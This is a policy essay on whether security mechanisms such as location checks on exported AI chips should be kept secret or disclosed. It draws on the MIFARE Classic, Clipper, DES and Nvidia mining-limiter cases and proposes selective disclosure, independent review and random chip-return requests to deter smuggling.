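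On 28 December 2007, researchers announced at a hacker conference in Germany that they had recovered the Mifare cipher from the chip itself, according to UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, Nohl, Evans and colleagues explain that they photographed the circuits through an ordinary microscope and used software to identify the components. They found no protection against tampering.

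The cipher was weak. Its keys had 48 bits, and equipment that Nohl and colleagues describe could try them all in under 50 minutes. The card's random numbers were also predictable. The cipher used about 400 basic circuit elements, while the smallest known version of AES, the public standard that replaced DES, needed 3,400. A MIFARE Classic cost about €0.50 in small quantities, and cards with established ciphers cost at least twice as much. NXP had therefore sold a cheap card whose security in practice depended mostly on the belief that nobody knew the cipher.

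Radboud University Nijmegen's *Ontmanteling contactloze chipkaart* (2008) records that a group at the university also found a flaw in the card on 7 March 2008. The group included Bart Jacobs, who with Hoepman had earlier argued for publishing source code. NXP asked a court to stop the university from publishing its article.

On 18 July the court refused to ban publication. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008), it held that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights, since NXP had not convincingly shown a pressing social need for one. The judge found that the university had acted with due care and that the public had a strong interest in knowing about the flaws. The court said that NXP's losses came from making and selling a faulty chip, not from the article (quoted in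 Silicon Semiconductor). Hall and colleagues make the more general point that a flaw exists whether or not anyone describes it.

The court was right about who was responsible, but this does not answer NXP's complaint about time. DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) reports that an NXP director regretted that the article would appear before the company could take extra security measures. NXP said some customers would need months to change their systems and others years. The researchers published in October 2008, seven months after the university's discovery. A software company might have fixed the flaw in that time, but nobody could update the cipher in cards already issued.

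Replacing a billion cards at €1 each would have cost €1 billion for the cards alone. The real figure was probably lower, since many of the cards were no longer in use. Hoepman and Jacobs had excluded devices that are hard to update, such as these cards, from their case for open source. In the harm formula, r was close to zero for the card, though an operator could still limit fraud in other ways, such as checking for suspicious journeys.

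Publication did help people who had not yet bought the cards. The Dutch government, which was planning a national travel card based on the MIFARE Classic, began to reconsider. NXP had already introduced a more secure successor, MIFARE Plus, and operators now had a reason to pay for it. If someone had published the cipher in 1995, operators could have rejected it before buying hundreds of millions of cards.

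NXP's design stayed secret for 14 years. An AI chip may be valuable for only about four, so a secret that lasted as long as NXP's would be adequate. But a state laboratory would have far more reason to investigate a $30,000 chip than anyone had to look for a way to get free bus rides, so the AI chip's secret might not last as long.

The hardware is also much harder to study now. The MIFARE chip measured about one square millimetre, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, which are far too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Examining an H100 takes more expensive equipment and much more time. Nohl and colleagues nonetheless thought their approach would work for large chips, because it was mostly automated. They had also reconstructed only the MIFARE chip's cipher and random number generator. A laboratory attacking a location check could likewise reconstruct only the parts of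 the chip it needed.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried before to restrict what buyers do with its chips. In early 2021, people were buying up graphics cards meant for video games and using them to "mine" Ethereum, which meant earning cryptocurrency by doing a great deal of computation. That February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card with a limiter designed to halve its mining speed. The company did not publish how the limiter recognised mining. It said a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that operates the card) would stop people from removing the limiter.

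Within three weeks, in March, Nvidia itself released a test driver containing internal code that turned the limiter off in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. In May it announced revised versions of several cards, with a stronger limiter.

Mining software developers then recovered the speed in stages. By August 2021 they could get about 70 percent of it on the revised cards, and in May 2022 the company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most models. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

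Over the 16 months from May 2021 to September 2022, an owner who installed each new program as it appeared would have mined at 50 percent of full speed for three months, 70 percent for nine and 100 percent for four, or about 74 percent on average. By this rough estimate, the revised limiter reduced the owner's mining by about a quarter, much less than Nvidia intended.

Once one programmer had found a way around the limiter, any owner could download the workaround. Defeating the limiter on each additional card therefore took almost no effort, however much skill the first success had required. The limiter worked entirely on the owner's computer, so Nvidia could not see failed attempts or reject a card that ran an old driver. A location check might do better because it involves a server that the owner does not control.

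The faulty driver also shows that secrecy can fail without a clever attack. In February 2022 thieves stole data from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the limiter, though it is not publicly known whether the stolen files helped anyone defeat it. Hoepman and Jacobs describe two earlier leaks, of source code for Diebold voting machines and for parts of Microsoft's Windows NT. Someone published an attack based on the Windows code within days. A company that keeps a location check secret has to plan for its own mistakes as well as for smugglers' attempts to defeat the check.

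### A public test of prototype processors

From July to October 2020, the US military's research agency, DARPA, invited outsiders to attack prototype processors that its contractors had designed to block common kinds of software attack. More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the test and found ten flaws, seven of them critical. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the labour would have cost about $130,000 per flaw, far less than the cost of replacing chips already in use.

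The designers learned of the flaws while they could still change the hardware, an opportunity NXP's customers did not have. But the result does not show how many flaws remained, so the ten found could have been nearly all of them or a small fraction. DARPA also did not run a similar test on a secret design for comparison.

The researchers also worked remotely, so they could not attack the hardware physically as a smuggler could. In 2025, academic teams showed that physical access and inexpensive equipment were enough to defeat the protected execution features of Intel and AMD server chips and extract keys used for attestation. A remote test with any number of participants would probably have missed such attacks.

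### What these cases can show

| Case | What was secret | How long it lasted | Who exposed it | Repair | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Reasons for the design | 16 years for the attack, 18 for the reasons | Academics, then a designer | Not needed for the tables; triple encryption for the short key | Reduced suspicion without ending it |
| Clipper | The cipher and parts of the access field | One year until Blaze's finding, five until the cipher's release | A researcher with NSA cards, then the government | Safeguards in production cards | Embarrassed a scheme that was probably failing |
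| MIFARE Classic | The cipher | 14 years | Independent researchers | New cards only | Warned operators, but before many could switch |
| Mining limiter | How it worked | Three weeks until the faulty driver, 15 months until a full bypass | Nvidia by accident, then mining programmers | Partly, in revised cards | Gave every owner a bypass |

DES had a 56-bit key, Clipper a 16-bit checksum and MIFARE Classic a 48-bit key, all of which were too short. Outsiders knew these lengths before the secret parts of the designs came out. A competent reviewer could have objected to any of them after reading a one-page description, and critics of DES did object to its key length. NXP's secrecy about MIFARE Classic made the short key harder to exploit, since an attacker could not try every key without knowing the cipher, but it also made it easier for NXP to keep selling the card.

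The table includes only designs that somebody exposed, so it doesn't show that secrets always fail. The public has no way of knowing whether the Defense Department's anti-tamper features have kept every foreign laboratory out for 20 years, and it doesn't hear about every covert tracker that smugglers failed to find. Secrecy can also look more successful than it is, because an attacker who breaks a secret design may tell nobody. On 27 December 2007, NXP's cipher would have counted as a successful secret, even if criminals had broken it years before.

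Each of the four cases differs from a location check on an exported AI chip in its adversary, its purpose, or both. DES protected the people who used it, so they had no reason to defeat it. Clipper and the mining limiter restricted their own users, but few people bought a Clipper device, and miners did not risk prison by removing the limiter. Travel cards had many dishonest holders, but each had little to gain. An AI chip smuggler has more money at stake than any of these users and may have a state's help, but must keep deceiving a server and avoid arrest.

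The cases therefore don't show whether a design would stay secret for the roughly four years that an AI chip stays valuable. Secrets in the table lasted from three weeks to 18 years, and the cases are too few and too different for an average to be useful. They are better evidence about how easily a flawed design can be repaired. The NSA could change Clipper cards because it had hardly begun to distribute them, and DARPA's contractors could change their processors because no factory had made them yet. By contrast, NXP had sold a billion cards by the time anyone told its customers what was wrong with them.

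## Disclosing some things and not others

Selective disclosure means publishing some kinds of information about a mechanism and limiting others to named groups. Neither full secrecy nor full publication would have suited the transport operators that bought NXP's cards, because they needed to know about the card's weaknesses before buying it and needed any method for copying it to stay unpublished afterwards.

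Even strong critics of secrecy accept some selective disclosure. Hall and colleagues describe openness in security as a way of reasoning about "what to disclose to whom", which does not require publishing every detail. They add that security researchers generally prefer to release the details of a new attack in stages.

The best argument for selective disclosure is that the same information can help some people much more than others. If a chip's design is public, buyers can look for a backdoor, while smugglers with a laboratory learn little from it that they couldn't learn by examining the chip. Publishing a list of next week's inspections would help smugglers a great deal and honest buyers hardly at all. A single rule for both would either keep the design from buyers or give the list to smugglers. Petitcolas's rule that secrets should be easy to replace also favours hiding the list, which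 is easier to change than the design.

### Who could receive what

The table suggests who should have access to each of the seven kinds of information. "Vetted testers" are outside engineers who have passed a background check and agreed to keep what they learn confidential. "Officials" are those with a clearance and a need to know. Commerce could inform them through a classified annex, for example.

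| Kind of information | Public | Buyers | Vetted testers | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Which chips have checks, and that hidden trackers are sometimes used | Same as the public | Same as the public | Which shipments have trackers |
| Design | The protocol and distance formula | Same as the public | Circuit designs for key storage | Government evaluations |
| Source code | The program on the owner's server | Firmware, under a non-disclosure agreement | All code, including the verifier's | Whatever an investigation needs |
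| Settings | Time limits and rough server coverage | Results for their own chips | A test copy of the verifier | Alarm rules, reserve servers and chips selected for checks |
| Keys | Public keys | Public keys | Chips with disposable test keys | Public keys |
| Known weaknesses | Number, severity and repairs | Early warning if their own data is at risk | Technical details | Technical details |
| Data | Annual totals | Their own records | Records without names | Records for each site |

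Nobody in the table receives the secret keys. A tester can attack a chip that has a disposable key, and an official can check a signature with the public key. Any copy of the secret keys outside the chips would be an obvious target for thieves. Tee and Happel propose chip fingerprints in case someone extracts a key. Unlike public keys, the reference measurements for these fingerprints should stay private with the verifier, because someone who knew exactly what readings the verifier expected might be able to fake them.

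Sharing firmware with buyers is riskier than publishing the program that runs on the owner's server, because a buyer may be a front for smugglers. A non-disclosure agreement would not deter a company that plans to disappear. Nvidia could limit access to large, established customers and let independent laboratories review the firmware for everyone else.

The data needs protection mainly for the owners' sake. O'Gara and colleagues argue that rules are needed on how third parties may obtain information from chips and what they may do with it, to protect companies' trade secrets and users' privacy.

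### A location test anyone can check

A recent experiment shows how much of a location check can be public. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes timing signals to a rented Nvidia B200, using as landmarks 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. The researchers discarded one probe because it reported an impossibly short time for its registered position. Measurements from the other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

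The closest probe measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds. This gives a radius around the probe of 79 km at the speed of light in fibre, or about 119 km at the speed of light in a vacuum. The measurement has a public ID number, so anyone can look up the times and repeat the calculation.

Publishing the method gave the chip's host no way to make a signal arrive sooner. Alpay and Alpay point out that a host can still add delay, switch the chip off or refuse to answer, but it could do all of this without knowing the method.

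### Server sites and time limits

The experiment suggests that server sites can be public too, but publishing them is riskier for an enforcement agency than for a researcher. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone who takes control of a landmark server could falsify its timings. With a full list of addresses, an attacker would know which machines to break into.

Each challenge reveals its server's address to the chip's owner, so the list of servers is unlikely to stay secret for long. BIS could publish the cities with servers so that honest buyers would know whether they were close enough to pass. It could also hold some servers in reserve, since a smuggler who had prepared for the usual servers might be unprepared for a challenge from a new one. BIS would need to replace the reserve servers as it used them.

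Limits on how long a chip may take to respond are easier to publish in some places than in others. A chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Sanya, the nearest large Chinese city to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so a smuggler who knows the limit still cannot meet it from China. A data centre in Johor should have little trouble meeting it.

Near a Chinese border, a limit loose enough for honest owners to pass may also let through chips on the other side. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that the checks are precise to about 50 miles (80 km), while specialists consulted for *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) described early prototypes as accurate to a few hundred miles. The number of nearby servers could explain much of this difference. Alpay and Alpay found that the tightest radius for a second chip, which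 was far from any reliable probe, was 298 km.

Tang and Tran conclude that officials will have to choose between flagging legitimate chips near borders and missing diverted ones. The public should probably know which BIS has chosen, even though a smuggler would learn that a particular border region is a good place to hide chips. BIS could compensate with more inspections there.

Alarm rules are a better candidate for secrecy. If BIS announced that it investigated a site only when more than 50 chips failed, a smuggler could take 49. Tang and Tran describe a similar problem with limits on cloud computing, where a customer could split one large job among about ten clusters to keep each below the limit. An honest owner needs to know how to pass the check, but not how many failures BIS will tolerate.

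### Flaws that nobody has repaired

Companies usually tell customers about a flaw so that customers can protect themselves. This reason is weaker when the flaw only lets a chip's owner deceive a location check, since the owner is not the victim. Nvidia, BIS and the oversight committees need the details of such a flaw, but the people running the chips do not.

Many flaws will not clearly belong to this category. A method for extracting a signing key might also let an intruder bypass the protections on a customer's data, in which case buyers would need a prompt warning. Nvidia could tell them which chips are affected and what precautions to take without explaining the attack.

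BIS could also publish a fallback plan in advance for when a check stops being reliable, such as more inspections for the affected chip model. CSIS notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act did not specify how to verify location if someone compromised the chip's protected environment. Putting the fallback plan into effect would reveal that the model had a problem, but not how to exploit it.

### Independent laboratories

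Laboratories already review AI chips and publish part of what they find. The Open Compute Project, an industry body whose members include most large chip and computing companies, runs a programme called S.A.F.E. for reviewing data-centre hardware and firmware. According to the project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, one aim is to overcome the competitive objections that stop companies from sharing source code with independent testers.

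A review works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer chooses a laboratory from an approved list.
2. The laboratory examines the manufacturer's threat model, a description of the attacks the product should resist.
3. It reviews the product within an agreed scope.
4. It gives the manufacturer a confidential full report and a digitally signed short one for publication.

The scope of a review matters for exported chips. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) lists resistance to physical attack as a separate scope, covering parts such as the security processor and long-term secrets. A short report on a narrower review could be entirely positive without covering the attacks a smuggler is most likely to try. NCC Group, another reviewer, cautions that the process assures readers only that someone carried out a review in a standard way.

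Microsoft names AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a published short report of a review, for its MI300X AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has a government-backed certificate under FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. The certificate's security policy is public. The certificate is for Level 2 of four, which requires tampering to leave visible signs, and these help only if somebody later inspects the chip. Neither review tested a location check.

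Independent review for export control would need new arrangements. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to carry out inspections, but no accreditation system exists yet. Tang and Tran explain that H200s licensed for China must already pass through a US testing laboratory so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. If such sales resumed, the laboratory could also record each chip's fingerprint or examine a sample of the chips for tampering.

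### Paying people to find flaws

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed more demanding tests. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, run "red teams", groups that attack a system with its owner's permission. It also proposes a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of existing AI chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), also from CNAS, again recommends red teams and rewards, and suggests working with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. DARPA's test of prototype processors is a precedent, although its participants had no physical access.

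Nvidia began its own programmes in the same month that Baker and colleagues noted their absence. *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced two private reward programmes and an unpaid one for reports about any Nvidia product. By November 2026, Nvidia also had a public programme that paid between $150 and $15,000, but only for flaws in two sets of software tools. It did not cover Fleet Intelligence, firmware or key storage. The private programmes may cover more, but their terms are not public.

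The top public reward is less than half the price of one smuggled chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024, which is about $36,000 to $50,000 each.

The exclusions are a bigger problem than the price. Both the paid programme and the unpaid Nvidia programme exclude attacks that require physical access to a victim's device, and "man in the middle" attacks, in which someone intercepts or relays messages. This is sensible for protecting ordinary customers, who lock their data centres, but a location check has to work against an owner who has unlimited physical access and a motive to relay messages. A researcher who bought a chip to test and extracted its signing key could not be sure that Nvidia would accept the report.

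### Private notice and a deadline

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells the manufacturer about a flaw, then publishes it after a delay that allows time for repairs. The delay may have a fixed limit. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days. In 2025 it also began announcing the affected product and the deadline about a week after each report, without describing the flaw.

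Nvidia encourages coordinated disclosure and publicly thanks outsiders who reported flaws in 2026. But its rules forbid researchers from publishing without written permission and set no deadline for Nvidia to decide. A researcher who disagreed with a long delay would have to break the rules or stay silent.

A 90-day deadline works well for software but badly for circuits, which Nvidia might need years to replace. A flaw in a location check could instead be disclosed in stages. Nvidia might have a week to tell BIS, and BIS might have 90 days to tell the oversight committees what it was doing about the flaw. The researcher could publish the details once BIS no longer relied on the affected feature, or after a fixed number of years, whichever came first. These periods are illustrative, but without some final date Nvidia could delay publication forever.

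Executive Order 13526 already requires an official who classifies information to set a date or event for its release. If the official cannot identify an earlier one, the usual period is 10 years, though it can be as long as 25. An AI chip is likely to stay valuable for only about four years, much less than the usual 10. For many chip flaws, the official could choose the day BIS stops relying on the affected model, unless newer chips have the same weakness.

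| Procedure | Position for AI chips in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Laboratory review with a public summary | In use for some chips, but not shown to cover location checks |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | In use for some Nvidia software; CNAS has proposed a prize for hardware |
| Private notice to the manufacturer | In use at Nvidia, without a fixed publication deadline |
| Fixed publication deadline | Borrowed from software security |
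| Accredited export auditors | Proposed |
| Random requests to return chips | Proposed |
| Release of classified findings on a set date | Borrowed from general government practice |

### Why a published chance of detection can deter

BIS can publish how likely it is to catch a smuggler without revealing which chips it will check. Suppose a smuggler gains V from each diverted chip if nobody detects the diversion, and loses L if BIS does. If q is the chance of detection, the average profit is

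(1 − q)V − qL

Smuggling stops paying when this is below zero, which happens when

q > V / (V + L)

If a smuggler gains $20,000 on a chip that gets through and loses $60,000 on one that is caught, smuggling breaks even when the chance of detection is 20,000 / 80,000, or 25 percent. The loss might consist of the chip itself and a share of the fines. These figures are invented but plausible beside a chip price of $36,000 to $50,000. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the smuggler makes an average of $4,000 a chip, and at 30 percent loses the same amount.

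Whether someone smuggles chips depends on what they believe q to be. If BIS secretly catches 60 percent of diversions but smugglers think it catches 5 percent, they will keep smuggling. BIS will make many arrests, but the check will not deter anyone until news of it spreads. If BIS publishes the rate, the check can both catch and deter smugglers, provided nobody outside BIS knows which chips it will check next.

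The calculation assumes that smugglers care only about average profit. A much lower risk may deter someone who fears prison, while a buyer with state backing may value the chips far more. If V were $100,000, the threshold would rise to 62.5 percent.

It also assumes that detection leads to punishment. Suppose only a fraction c of detected smugglers lose L, and the rest keep their gains. The threshold becomes

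q > V / [c(V + L)]

If c is 50 percent, BIS has to detect more than half of diversions, and if c is below 25 percent, even detecting all of them is not enough. This is a serious problem for export controls because a shell company may have closed its office before an investigator arrives.

### Random requests to return a chip

Avellar and Grunewald propose a check that fits this reasoning well. BIS would keep a registry of exported chips and their owners, and pick serial numbers at random. The owner of a selected chip would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check it and send it back. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation or an inspection.

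BIS knows the sampling rate exactly because it sets the rate, but it would have to estimate how many diverted chips a timing check misses. BIS could publish the rate, the deadline and the consequences of failure, and keep only the selected serial numbers secret. It could draw those numbers on the morning it sends the requests, so that a leak would give smugglers almost no time to react.

The burden on honest owners seems modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. They expect return requests to add only a small fraction to this rate, and suggest that BIS lend owners a replacement in the meantime.

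To see what such a programme could achieve, suppose that BIS requests 0.45 percent of chips a year, which is more than they envisage. For one diverted chip, the chance of a request is far below the 25 percent threshold. But if one missing chip leads investigators to the whole batch, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one request among all *n* diverted chips:

1 − (1 − 0.0045)ⁿ

The last column of the table assumes that the smuggler manages to satisfy half of the requests by some trick.

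| Diverted chips | Chance of detection in a year | Chance if half the requests fail to expose the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 25% | 13% |
| 128 | 44% | 25% |
| 2,400 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The last row matches the size of a real case that CNAS describes. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A single early inspection would have found nothing wrong, but return requests could have continued after the chips had left. At one tenth of the rate, 0.045 percent a year, the chance of detecting this batch would still have been about 66 percent.

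These results depend heavily on investigators being able to trace the whole batch from one missing chip. If the smuggler could blame the missing chip on theft or a fault and be penalized only for that one, return requests would deter almost nobody. Registering the chips in the names of many small companies would also help the smuggler, unless BIS could link the companies.

Smugglers' tricks are also a concern. Avellar and Grunewald mention replicas and chips with swapped serial numbers, which embassy staff would have to learn to recognise. A smuggler might also fly a chip back to Malaysia in time to meet a request, since Shenzhen is only about four hours from Kuala Lumpur. Requiring an established shipping company, as they suggest, would make this harder because its records show where it collected the package. But a courier could bring the chip into Malaysia first and hand it over there.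 A smuggler could manage this for one request, but it would be much harder for the roughly 11 requests a year that a batch of 2,400 chips would receive.

BIS would also need an accurate registry, which is difficult when chips pass through foreign resellers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### If the published figure is low

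Publishing q, the share of diversions that BIS catches, can backfire. Suppose smugglers believe that q is 40 percent, and BIS then reveals that it is 10 percent. Smugglers who expected to lose an average of $12,000 per diverted chip would now expect to make $12,000. The published rate of return requests would similarly reassure anyone planning to divert eight chips.

BIS might therefore want to publish only good results, but smugglers would soon learn to take silence as a sign that the checks were weak. BIS could instead report bad results to the oversight committees at once and publish them after a fixed period, during which it would have to improve the checks.

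Several checks together may exceed the threshold even if none does alone. If timing checks catch 15 percent of diversions, return requests 10 percent and informants 5 percent, and the three are independent, the combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 27 percent. Publishing only the combined figure would also keep smugglers from learning which check is weakest. IAPS recommends rewards for whistleblowers, which could raise the chance of detection without changing the chips.

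BIS could also seek heavier penalties. With a 10 percent chance of detection, a smuggler's loss would have to exceed $180,000 per chip to deter smuggling. BIS could instead concentrate its checks in a few countries and publish a high rate for those countries, though some smugglers would move elsewhere.

Smugglers also need a reason to believe the figure, since BIS would benefit from exaggerating it. For return requests, BIS could choose the year's serial numbers in advance and publish a cryptographic hash of the list combined with a long random number. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. At the end of the year, an auditor could compare the list with the hash and with the requests BIS sent. But the list would exist for a whole year and could leak, so BIS would have to choose between this assurance and the safer same-day draw.

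### Leaks, captured testers and cautious officials

Restricted information becomes harder to protect as more people receive it. Suppose each person with access has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure). Over four years, the chance of a leak is 18 percent if five people have access and 87 percent if 50 do. If 50 testers and engineers have read a design, the mechanism should therefore be able to work even after the design leaks.

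Vetted groups have leaked before. Microsoft runs a programme that gives approved security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was investigating whether another leak from the programme had helped Chinese hackers attack its SharePoint software. Giving testers only the part they are reviewing would limit the damage from a leak, but they might miss flaws that involve several parts.

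Manufacturers can also gain too much influence over the people who check their work. Under the Open Compute Project's programme, the company under review picks the laboratory, which may want that company's future business. BIS could instead assign the laboratory and receive the full report directly. The published summary should at least state what the laboratory did not test, since the five experts who approved the Clipper chip's cipher had not examined the part of the chip that failed.

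A manufacturer that controls disclosure may also tell the wrong people. In June 2017, researchers privately told Intel about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, which became public the following January. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned some large customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. Intel may have been trying to prepare fixes with the firms that needed them most. But if the flaw were in an export control mechanism, telling customers first could warn the people the mechanism was meant to catch.

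Giving officials more control would reduce that risk but might lead to too much secrecy, because officials are more likely to be blamed for releasing something harmful than for withholding something harmless. Commerce could counter this by requiring each restriction to have an end date and a written explanation of how the information would help a smuggler. An outside auditor such as GAO could check the explanations. The end dates would not help much if they were routinely extended, so Congress could require a new justification for each extension and a public count of restrictions kept past their original end date.
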